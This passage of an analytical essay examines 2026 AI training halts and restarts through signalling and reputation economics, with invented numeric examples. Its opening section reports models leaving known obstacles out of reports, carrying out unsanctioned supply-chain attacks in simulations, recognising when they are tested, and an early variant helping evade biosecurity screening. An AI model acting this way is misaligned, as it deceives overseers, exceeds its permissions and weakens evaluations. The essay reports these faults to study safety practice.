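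Jain had measured GPT-6.1 Astra against the same predecessor, so the two sets of results can be compared. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to stay within its instructions as well as that predecessor did, if the tests of agents at work cover that fault, but it seems to have recovered only part of the loss in honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and leaving a known obstacle out of a report is very close to the first fault Jain described. The new model's lapse may be much milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may have weighed it against improvements elsewhere. Without all three models' scores on the same two tests, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the faults or lowered its standard for release.

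Matching GPT-6 Astra is also a modest achievement. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tasks models face get harder and the tests get more misleading. OpenAI reported in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which gives some support to his point about the tests.

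Outside evaluators examined the new model before its launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) concerns biological misuse, which was not one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received access on 26 October and tested several variants of the model with different safeguards. With the separate filters disabled, an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade screening, unlike previous Astra models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. AISI's results bear more directly on the model's own conduct, and Mowshowitz discusses them under the heading "Misaligned!", which suggests that they were not entirely favorable.

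OpenAI's decision in September was believable as a response to a real concern, because Jain named the faults and the company gave up a launch planned for the following weeks. The November release left doubt about whether the company had resolved that concern first.

### Anthropic's suspension of general release

In the essay of 30 November that announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, Amodei also said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These filters are meant to stop people from using a model for things like cyberattacks or weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model did by itself.

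A condition about filters has an advantage over one about alignment, because outsiders can test it. They could use SecureBio's method, which is to run one model with the filters on and then off, and count how many harmful requests get through each time. Anthropic could set a passing score in advance and let an outside group report whether the filters reached it. If Anthropic says only that the filters must improve, almost any upgrade would satisfy the condition, and observers would have to take the company's word that the improvement was large enough.

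The same model may also be released when the suspension ends, with better filters around it. This cycle would then be easier to assess than OpenAI's, because nobody would have to work out whether a successor had inherited the original fault.

### What a harmless release proves

If Anthropic lifts its suspension next spring and no disaster follows, some people will certainly say that the wait was pointless, as they said of GPT-2. Suppose a cautious forecaster had put the chance of serious harm from releasing a model at 10 per cent and a sceptic had put it at 1 per cent. The forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance of no serious harm and the sceptic gave 99 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for a harmless release is about 0.91. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should, after such a release, give the forecaster a 48 per cent chance of being right. Ten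 such releases would lower that to about 28 per cent, if the risks were independent and any harm would have been noticed.

One harmless release is strong evidence against a warning that harm is nearly certain, but weak evidence against a warning of an unlikely disaster. OpenAI never said in 2019 how likely it thought misuse was, so critics could treat its warning as a claim that harm was nearly certain, while defenders could treat it as a warning of an unlikely disaster.

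If the developer used the delay to fix the problem, both the forecaster and the sceptic would expect a quiet launch, so it provides almost no evidence of who was right beforehand. OpenAI gives this sort of account of GPT-6 Astra, citing the repairs it made during its first training halt, including stronger alignment training. Before the launch, it also added protections against harmful cyber actions and made the model harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are far too weak, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice.

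It is easier to judge whether precautions were needed when someone releases a comparable model without them, as happened with GPT-2. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model the same size as the largest version of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released that version. No wave of misuse followed. This suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate risk and that the last months of withholding achieved little, although few would-be abusers may have heard of the copy.

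Where no such copy exists, a developer can itself test its withheld and released versions on the same tasks. SecureBio did this in a small trial. The early variant's weak refusals were a gap in one layer of protection, and the update closed it, so the testing before launch was useful in that respect. But the production filters had caught every request, so the gap alone would probably not have hurt anyone on launch day. Records of attacks that the safeguards blocked after release would also help show whether anyone had attempted one.

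## What the cost of a halt tells observers

Outsiders can seldom test whether the danger behind a halt was real, but they can often see that the halt was expensive. A developer's willingness to give up a month of training is evidence that it is worried only if an unworried developer would lose more from the same halt. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

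### Why an expensive act can separate two types

Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell less productive applicants, worth 1 to the employer, from more productive ones, worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this model does not make them more productive. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive ones will get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, everyone hired is as productive as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change it.

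The same reasoning applies if developers replace applicants and halts replace education. In an invented example, being believed to be safety-minded is worth 60 to a developer, because regulators then leave it alone and its staff stay. Each day of a halt costs a safety-minded developer 2 and an indifferent one 4. To win that belief, the indifferent developer will halt for at most 15 days (60 ÷ 4) and the safety-minded one for at most 30 (60 ÷ 2). Observers who see a halt of between 15 and 30 days can therefore conclude that the developer is safety-minded. They can't tell from a ten-day halt, because either developer would make one.

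The daily cost of a halt differs between the two developers even though both lose the same work. Suppose the lost work is worth 5 a day to each. The halt also lowers the chance of an accident, a reduction that the safety-minded developer values at 3 a day and the indifferent developer, which cares only about lawsuits and bad press, values at 1. The net daily cost is therefore 2 for the safety-minded developer and 4 for the indifferent one.

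This difference disappears once the repair is finished, because another idle day makes nobody safer and costs each developer the full 5. If the repair takes ten days, only halts of between 14 and 18 days separate the two. A careful developer would therefore have to stay idle for at least four days after the repair to prove itself by cost alone. Spence noticed the same waste in education, where a higher threshold uses up more resources without sorting applicants any better.

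If a halted day cost both developers 3, both would be willing to halt for 20 days, and observers could not tell them apart by the length of a halt. Spence's condition is that the act must cost less for the type that the sender claims to be.

Rewards for halting also weaken the test. Spence adds any other return on education to the wage, and rewards for halting can be treated the same way. If investors reward each halted day with 2, the indifferent developer loses only 2 a day and the safety-minded one loses nothing. The indifferent developer will then halt for up to 30 days, so the minimum length that distinguishes the two rises from 15 days to 30. At a reward of 4 a day, the indifferent developer would be willing to stay halted indefinitely, and no length would be enough. It therefore matters whether the rise in Anthropic's share price after its November announcement was a reward for the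 delay.

The indifferent developer may also gain more from being believed. Patell and Guest (2026) describe this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* for states that want to reassure their rivals. A state that secretly plans aggression gains more from a rival's trust than a peaceful state does, so it will accept at least as great a loss to obtain it. If being believed is worth 120 to the indifferent developer, perhaps because strict regulation would hurt it most, it too will stay halted for 30 days, and observers can't tell from the halt which kind of developer it is.

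Spence also described a market in which everyone gets the same education and the employer learns nothing from it. Halts could become just as uninformative if the public assumed the worst of any developer that did not stop for a week after an accident, because every developer would then stop for a week as a formality. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. That does not fit two companies that halted five times between them in about five months, so his model is a guide to what a single halt can show on its own.

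### What a statement can add

Developers pay for their halts and also explain them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what a costless statement can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome. They found that the speaker will reveal only the range in which the truth falls, and that the listener can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

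Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator wants the halt to last as many days as the score, and the developer wants it to be 10 days shorter. For both, the harm from a halt of the wrong length grows with the square of the error. The developer cannot credibly report the exact score, because the regulator would expect it to understate the number. It can credibly say whether the score is above or below 70. The regulator then orders 85 days or 35, the middle of each range. A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants 60 days, which is equally far from both, so a developer on either side of the line has no reason to lie. If the two wanted halts only 2 days apart, the developer could credibly report which of up to five ranges contained the score. If they wanted halts 25 days apart, the regulator would learn nothing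 from the developer's report.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that, at the extremes, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener with identical interests and nothing to one with directly opposed interests. A company's own safety staff should therefore learn more from its announcement of a halt than a rival does. The theory also makes the vagueness of most announcements look less suspicious, since outsiders would have little reason to believe a precise figure for the danger.

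### Four ways to pay

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can make its word credible. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which it has to pay for whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that its own voters will punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

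A developer that ties its hands runs a comparable risk, because a badly worded restart condition may keep it halted after the danger has gone. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, finds that states usually avoid tying their hands because they value flexibility. Companies may leave their restart conditions vague for the same reason.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more methods by considering when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later actions change it. Installment costs come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but recovers some of them if it keeps its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters makes a later war less costly for itself, so its threat to fight becomes more believable.

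| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example from a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | By the time of the signal | None | A training month already lost |
| Installment | Later | None, if the developer cannot stop paying | Staff reassigned to safety work for the coming year |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public restart condition |
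| Reducible | By the time of the signal | It recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that it gets back if it restarts only on its stated terms |

Most real halts combine these costs. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, some of the time had probably already passed and was a sunk cost. The remaining weeks were an installment cost, which the company could avoid by restarting early. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people who worked on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Their absence will slow those teams every month, but the company can quietly move them back. Quek notes that a sender who can stop incurring installment costs may need to tie its hands as well. Anthropic could do that by publicly promising how long the transfers will last.

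A restart condition binds a developer only if outsiders can recognise a breach and somebody will punish it. By this standard, OpenAI's September commitment to close a particular gap and do more red-teaming bound it more tightly than its promise to resume only when it was confident in its safeguards.

A partial halt is a smaller sunk cost because the developer still benefits from the work that continues. If half the work continues and the daily costs in the example fall by half, to 1 and 2, the indifferent developer can hold out for 30 days, so a partial halt must last twice as long as a full one to prove the same thing.

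Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults. Each read that a country had threatened war over territory and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to follow through. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The drop at 2 could be chance, but it fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Tied hands and installment costs produced the same pattern, though for installment costs the rating at 10 was not clearly higher than at 0. Reducible costs were the only kind for which the rating rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

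If people treat halts the same way, a short partial halt will make a developer no more credible than a press statement would, whereas even a small refundable deposit would help. However, the experiment differs from a real halt because participants judged a single threat by an unnamed country, and Quek told them exactly what it had cost.

### Costly signals applied to AI

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI, mostly using policies as examples. A public commitment to test models ties hands, building test facilities is a sunk cost, accounting for AI chip use in data centres is an installment cost, and investing in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. They define a costly signal as one whose sender loses something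 by backing down. Strictly, that definition fits only tying hands.

One of the three case studies in "Decoding Intentions" concerns the release of language models. Its main example, which is close to a safety halt, is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a product of similar ability. The paper counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and argues that the delay made its commitment to safety more credible. OpenAI took the much less expensive step of publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks alongside the model. The paper judges that this did less for OpenAI's reputation because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

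An observer in 2023 might have inferred that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, but its later decisions only partly fit that inference. The Next Web reported that in 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier safety commitments with one to match its competitors' efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Then in April the company announced that another model, Mythos, was too powerful for public release, as the observer would have expected.

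Patell and Guest call part of this difficulty the "type shift problem". Signalling models usually treat a player's type as fixed, but a developer's leaders and their aims change. A costly halt is evidence about the developer under the pressures it faced at the time, but weaker evidence about what the same company will do after a stock-market listing or a change of chief executive.

### How well outsiders can judge the cost

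All this assumes that observers know roughly what a halt costs, and usually they do not. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had delayed pretraining a new model to protect its weights from theft. It also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so these disclosures are a little more credible than a press statement. But companies also use a prospectus to list what might go wrong, and a warning that revenue may suffer does not establish that it did.

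The article appeared eleven days before Amodei's essay, and it is unclear whether the prospectus describes the delay he announced or an earlier one. If it was the same delay, investors could have known about it before the share price rose, which would make the rise even harder to interpret.

Better-informed observers are another answer to the problem. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) extends Spence's model by giving some employers their own imperfect information about applicants. Some of the most productive applicants then skip the expensive education, and the best-informed employers hire them anyway. A developer that opened its halts to competent inspectors could likewise restart as soon as its repair was done, without the extra idle days it would need if observers could judge a halt only by its cost. The CSET paper cautions that officials may misread a signal if they do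 not know the technology well enough.

A halt may also coincide with a gap in the schedule or a shortage of computing power. A careful developer and a careless one would then both lose almost nothing by halting, so even a long halt doesn't help observers tell them apart. This is less of a concern for halts that follow an accident, because the company did not choose the date. A developer that halts before anything has gone wrong can choose a convenient time. Admirers praised Anthropic's November delay because no incident had forced it, but that also makes it harder to know how much the company gave up. Moving the staff is better evidence, since a gap between training runs would not by itself give a company reason to take people off those teams.

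A rich company can afford to halt even if it doesn't care about safety. If an indifferent developer is so rich that a halted day costs it only 2, it will hold out exactly as long as a poorer developer that cares. Observers should therefore compare the cost with what the company had at stake. That includes more than money, since even a rich company cannot easily buy back its place in a race.

In a close race, a short halt may be expensive enough to be informative. If competition doubles the daily costs in the example, to 4 and 8, a halt of between 7.5 and 15 days distinguishes the two developers, so ten days is now enough. Amodei relies on this kind of reasoning when he describes six weeks as very substantial. A halt costs less, however, if rivals halt at the same time.

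### A pause as a signal to China

The same reasoning applies to governments. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible "to buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks making AI safe will require many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down alone for that long without falling behind. If negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

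A pause seems to meet Spence's condition, because it would be a greater loss to an American government bent on winning the race than to one that feared the technology. China could therefore learn something from it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A pause of that length could use up the entire lead, so it would be hard to dismiss as a mere gesture.

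The cost of a halt is also the main reason to oppose one. Amodei called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard the safety problem is, since someone who expects to solve it within a year or two has little reason to give up the lead to send a signal.

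Patell and Guest study a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but several of their points are relevant to a pause. They argue that spending money up front does not reassure a rival, because an aggressive state would gladly spend it and strike later. A real pause is harder to exploit this way, because the aggressive state would give up some of the power it meant to use. They also argue that reassurance need not be complete, because a rival already unsure whether the United States is dangerous may need only a modest change in its beliefs to choose restraint.

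Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Chinese officials might therefore read a halt at OpenAI or Anthropic as evidence about the United States, even though the US president has said that the country will not be putting on the brakes.

The hardest part would be proving that a national pause was real. A government that paused in public and kept training in secret would give up almost nothing, so Chinese officials would need to know that no hidden data centre was still running. Patell and Guest think ruling this out might require something as intrusive as tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

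## What a quick restart tells observers

The sooner a developer restarts, the less it loses by halting. Observers then have to decide why the halt was short. The developer may have found a real fault and repaired it quickly, or found that nothing was wrong. It could also have staged the halt for an audience, or halted in earnest and then given in to pressure before the work was done.

Condon reported that in September 2026 lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, which gives a company a reason to stage a halt. Competition gives it a reason to cut a real one short. The example below groups staged and curtailed halts because the company's account is untrue in both cases. A curtailed halt is more dangerous, though, because it returns a system with a known fault to operation, while a staged halt involves no hazard.

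A repair that fails despite honest effort, as the controls OpenAI introduced in August may have done, does not fit neatly into any of these explanations. Observers judging the company's motives should group it with the repaired faults, while those judging the danger should group it with the halts that were cut short.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer hears of a halt but does not yet know how long it will last. The observer sees a 40 per cent chance of a real fault that the developer will repair before restarting, a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a 30 per cent chance of a staged or curtailed halt. The observer also thinks that, within 14 days, developers can repair 30 per cent of real faults and clear 80 per cent of false alarms, and that 90 per cent of staged or curtailed halts end.

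The developer restarts within 14 days. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of a restart that quick if the explanation is true, which gives 0.12, 0.24 and 0.27. Dividing each product by their total, 0.63, gives the new probabilities. A staged or curtailed halt is now the most likely explanation, at 43 per cent.

An outside reviewer then publishes a verified account of what caused the halt and how the developer dealt with it. The observer would expect such an account after 70 per cent of repaired faults and 50 per cent of false alarms, but after only 10 per cent of staged or curtailed halts, because a reviewer would usually notice that the evidence did not support the developer's explanation.

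| Explanation | At the start | Chance of restart within 14 days | After the restart | Chance of a verified account | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault, repaired | 40% | 0.3 | 19% | 0.7 | 36% |
| False alarm | 30% | 0.8 | 38% | 0.5 | 52% |
| Staged or curtailed halt | 30% | 0.9 | 43% | 0.1 | 12% |

All these inputs are invented, and some matter much more than others. The next table shows the probability of a staged or curtailed halt when one input changes at a time.

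| Input changed | After the restart | After the account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 12% |
| Developers repair 60% of real faults within 14 days | 36% | 9% |
| Only 50% of staged or curtailed halts end within 14 days | 29% | 7% |
| Observer starts at 10% for a staged or curtailed halt | 16% | 3% |
| Observer starts at 60% for a staged or curtailed halt | 72% | 32% |
| 30% of staged or curtailed halts produce such an account | 43% | 28% |
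| 60% of staged or curtailed halts produce such an account | 43% | 44% |

A quick restart raises suspicion only if staged or curtailed halts end within 14 days more often than other halts, which do so 51 per cent of the time in this example. A developer skilled at staging a halt would let it run long enough to look genuine. If half of all staged or curtailed halts lasted longer than 14 days, a quick restart would be very slightly reassuring.

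The last row describes an account that no outsider has verified. A developer could give such an account after any kind of halt, so it doesn't change the observer's estimate. Observers of OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September were roughly in this position. If the observer waits for a verified account and none comes, the probability that the halt was staged or curtailed rises from 43 to 61 per cent.

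Once the developer's account is verified, the most likely explanation for the quick restart is that the pause was a false alarm. Observers who no longer suspect the developer of bad faith may still decide that it pauses too readily.

### Why a careful developer often finds nothing

Suppose a ten-day halt loses 50 in work, at the 5 a day used earlier, and could prevent a harm of 1,000. The developer should halt if the chance of harm times 1,000 is more than 50, which means a chance above 5 per cent. At exactly 5 per cent, twenty halts lose 1,000 in work, and on average one of them prevents a harm of 1,000 while the other nineteen find nothing.

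Many warnings will be stronger than the weakest one that justifies a halt. If their chances of harm are spread evenly between 5 and 25 per cent, the average is 15 per cent and about 17 in 20 halts find nothing. That share rises when the potential harm is larger, because weaker warnings then justify a halt. If the harm is 10,000, the threshold is half a per cent, and 199 in 200 halts at that threshold find nothing.

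Better investigators should also have more false alarms. A team that can settle the question in five days loses 25 from a halt, which lowers the threshold for halting to 2.5 per cent. It should therefore halt more often than a slower team and restart sooner, so an observer who only counted quick restarts would rank it lower. If a halt would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

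A company could abuse this arithmetic to excuse any number of empty halts. Outsiders can guard against that if the company states its estimate of the danger each time. If it said 5 per cent each time, one would expect nineteen of twenty halts to be empty. If it said 30 per cent each time and those estimates were accurate, the chance of at most one real hazard in twenty halts would be less than 1 per cent, so a record of nineteen empty halts would show that its estimates did not deserve trust.

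A halt also gives the developer time to learn more before making a decision it cannot undo. Suppose a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right, carrying on has an expected cost of 100, and scrapping the training run costs 300. Halting for ten days to find out whether the warning is right costs 50, and the one-in-ten chance of then scrapping the run adds an expected 30. The total is 80, so halting is the cheapest of the three options.

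Halting is worthwhile only because the developer is free to restart, as it will in nine cases out of ten. If it could not, halting would bring the same loss as scrapping the run, and the developer would do better to carry on. By the same reasoning, the developer should restart once another day of halting would lose more than it could save. Suppose ten days of clean tests have reduced the chance of harm to 0.4 per cent. The remaining expected harm is 4, while another day of halting would lose 5, so even a test certain to settle the matter tomorrow would not be worth the delay. A careful developer therefore restarts with some doubt left, which can look like haste to an outsider who learns of the doubt later.

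### When changing course looks like admitting a mistake

A developer that cares about looking clever, as well as about harm and lost work, may hesitate to change course. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to appear to be a fast learner. The manager privately receives noisy evidence about the project's profitability, and abler managers receive more precise evidence. The market sees only the investments and infers ability from them. In equilibrium, managers at first overreact to their evidence, but later become too conservative and are unwilling to change their investments when new evidence arrives.

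An invented example shows where both temptations come from. Suppose a project's value is typically 10 above or below zero, an able manager's readings of it are typically off by 5, and a weaker manager's by 10. Both invest honestly, according to their best estimates. After one reading, the able manager's estimate is typically 8.9 away from zero and the weaker manager's 7.1, because the able manager can trust the reading more. After a second reading of the same quality, the able manager typically revises by 3.0 and the weaker manager by 4.1, because the able manager had less left to learn. Observers therefore come to associate ability with bold first moves and small corrections, which gives managers a reason to imitate both.

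Whether a halt or a restart looks like a reversal depends on which decision observers treat as the developer's first. An executive who approved a training run may feel that halting it would mean admitting a mistake. After a well-publicized halt, restarting a week later can look like a second admission, that the alarm was foolish. The wish to seem competent can therefore delay both the halt and the restart.

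The model fits developers in that they hold private evidence while outsiders see mainly when work stops and starts. It fits less well if the company presents the halt as an investigation, because the company has then not claimed that the danger is real, and a restart contradicts nothing. Restarting also brings in money and regains ground on competitors, which counteracts the temptation to persist with the halt. *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024) models an agent who gains reputation from both speed and accuracy, and finds that the agent may make an irreversible investment too early or too late. A restart that might cause irreversible harm resembles such an investment, and a company proud of its fast security team might restart too soon to prove that the team is fast.

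Li (2003), in *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems*, argues that changing one's mind can be a mark of high ability, so consistency does not always look better. In Li's model, an agent reports twice on whether a project is good, with better evidence the second time. The truth then comes out, and the employer judges the whole record. Li notes that the manager in Prendergast and Stole's model instead cares about reputation one period at a time.

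Suppose smart agents are right 70 per cent of the time at first and 90 per cent later, while average agents are right 50 and then 60 per cent of the time. If everyone is honest, smart agents change their minds in 34 per cent of cases and average agents in 50 per cent. But average agents are less confident in their new evidence, so they are more inclined to repeat their first answer. Once they hide more than about a third of their changes of mind, smart agents admit to changes more often than they do. Li's result depends on the truth becoming known, and after a halt it becomes only partly known.

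Halac and Kremer (2016), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, explain why a good record can make stopping harder. A manager runs a project and learns that it is bad only if it produces a loss that only the manager sees. The market sees only whether the project continues, and becomes more confident in it the longer it does, so quitting hurts the manager's reputation more as time passes. The manager quits if the loss arrives before a certain date, but after that date keeps the project going even knowing that it will lose money.

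In this model, the distortion is worse when people initially expected the project to be good. A developer with a long untroubled record might likewise have the most to lose by halting. Halac and Kremer also find that perfect public information about the project would remove the distortion, while sufficiently imprecise information makes it worse on average. By analogy, a vague but favourable outside review of a model could make a later halt more damaging to the developer. However, Halac and Kremer assume that stopping is permanent, and a developer that can restart has less to fear from a halt than the manager in their model has from quitting.

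### The honest mechanic

The manager in these models wants to look competent. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) examines an expert who wants to look honest, and finds that this wish can destroy all the value of the expert's work. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) describes the example, in which the expert is a car mechanic.

Suppose half the cars brought to a mechanic need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth -2. An honest mechanic shares the customer's gains and losses, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes once and sees which repairs the mechanic did in the past, but not whether the cars needed them. Under these conditions, the business fails in four steps.

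1. A customer gains 1 from an honest mechanic who does the right repair, and loses 0.5 on average to a dishonest one. Customers therefore stay away once the probability of dishonesty is above two thirds.
2. Every new engine doubles the odds of dishonesty, since the honest mechanic replaces half the engines and the dishonest one all of them. Starting from 10 per cent, the probability is 64 per cent after four engines in a row and 78 per cent after five. A fifth engine would end the business.
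3. An honest mechanic who has replaced four in a row, and whose next car really needs an engine, is tempted to do a tune-up instead. This hurts both mechanic and customer today, but it proves that the mechanic does not replace every engine.
4. The next customer foresees this. A mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs is worth minus 0.5 on average, so the customer stays away after four engines. The fourth engine is now the one that ends the business, and the argument repeats for the third, the second and the first, until nobody hires the mechanic at all.

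Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, calculates how patient the mechanic must be for this to happen, assuming customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. With the numbers above, the mechanic must give the future more than three quarters of the total weight. A mechanic who cared mostly about today would do the right repair.

Observers can see a quick restart but not whether it was justified. A careless developer always restarts quickly, and an honest one does so when the fault was small or absent. An honest developer that has lost most of its credibility therefore has a reason to stay halted after the repair, much as an honest mechanic might give a tune-up to a car that needs a new engine, to avoid being mistaken for a mechanic who always replaces engines. If observers instead suspect companies of halting for publicity, the halt itself looks suspicious, and an honest developer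 may skip one it needs.

The complete collapse in Ely and Välimäki's mechanic model is unlikely for AI developers, because several of its conditions don't hold. The model requires that customers can leave, and that later customers can't see what the mechanic does after earlier ones have left. An AI company's customers can leave, but regulators and the public remain exposed to what it does. Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives, as regulators and many employees do. A regulator may also be able to impose a harsher punishment than leaving, and Ely and colleagues show that the threat of one can keep the mechanic from making the wrong repair.

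Ely and colleagues also find that an honest mechanic can escape the collapse by giving customers a large enough sum of money, which the dishonest type in their model never does. A developer can similarly send a costly signal. The collapse also doesn't happen if customers are confident enough at the start that the mechanic will do the right repair regardless of how it affects business.

Inspection helps if it reveals both what the expert did and whether it was needed. In theory, only perfectly accurate inspection removes the problem for a very patient expert, and no inspection of a training cluster will be perfectly accurate. Forgetting may also help. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation, includes a version of the mechanic's problem in which customers sample past repairs and are less likely to see old ones. If the record fades fast enough, the mechanic stops choosing repairs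 to protect their reputation and chooses them based on what each car needs.

### Too few halts, and halts that last too long

Both distortions follow from one penalty. Suppose observers reduce their trust in any developer that restarts before day 14, a loss worth 30 to the developer, and each day of pausing loses it another 5. If the developer finishes its investigation and repairs on day 10, it will stay idle until day 14, because it would lose 20 by waiting and 30 by restarting immediately.

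The developer can also anticipate those four days when the next warning comes. The loss from a halt is now 70 instead of 50, so the threshold for halting rises from 5 to 7 per cent. The developer keeps working through every warning that falls between those levels, even though halting would have been worthwhile. Observers who wanted longer halts therefore also get fewer halts. A penalty that applied only when no verified account appeared would avoid most of this problem, because the developer could restart on day 10 and show what it had done, as some rules for ending halts require.

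There is good evidence that experts outside AI sometimes act too rarely, though none of it concerns safety halts. Halac and Kremer describe banks that roll over bad loans when they should force a bankruptcy, which appears to have played a large part in Japan's crisis of the early 1990s. They cite evidence that banks do this in good times, when admitting to a bad loan looks worse. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that drivers in California were 30 per cent more likely to return to an emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A garage there loses business by reporting a fault, even if the report is correct. But drivers have an obvious reason to prefer a pass, so they may not have thought the inspector was dishonest.

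The nearest measured case of people raising their threshold to avoid false alarms comes from the US National Weather Service. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers its warnings from 1986 to 2016. The Service gave advance warning of 26 per cent of tornadoes in 1986 and 70 per cent in 2011, but only about 50 per cent in 2013 to 2016. The share of warnings that were false alarms also fell after 2011. At a given level of skill, forecasters who require stronger evidence before issuing a warning will have fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

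Brooks and Correia interpret these figures as an "apparent" new emphasis on reducing false alarms. They inferred this from the pattern of warnings, so the forecasters' motives remain uncertain. Even if forecasters did want fewer false alarms, they may not have been trying to protect their reputation. Warnings also became shorter in 2012, which complicates the comparison. Most of the decline was among weak tornadoes, but changes in the mix of tornadoes explain less than a tenth of it. The case makes the first distortion plausible for safety halts, but it cannot show how large the distortion would be.

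The published accounts of the 2026 training halts do not show that either company skipped or prolonged a halt to protect its reputation. That is weak evidence that neither happened, because a halt that a company decided against leaves no public record, and an idle week after a repair looks the same from outside as a week of extra testing. Google's six-month suspension of Gemini's images of people could have included some waiting for the sake of appearance, but a high standard for the repair would have caused the same delay. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to compare the date the repair passed its final test with the date of the restart.

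## How repeated halts and restarts change a reputation

Three quick restarts give observers a record to judge a developer by, rather than a single event to interpret, and the developer knows they are judging it. A developer that expects more halts may therefore act now partly to influence what people will expect next time. Economists call this building a reputation, and two of their best-known models of it concern price wars.

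### Why an indifferent player may behave well

Suppose a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. If the store starts a price war, it loses 1 and the rival loses 0.5. If the store gives way, it earns nothing and the rival gains 0.5. If the rival stays out, the store earns 2. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the store's payoffs, the store can't deter the other nineteen rivals by fighting the first. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the store gives way. Everyone foresees this, so a fight in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the last rival, and the same argument applies all the way back to the first town.

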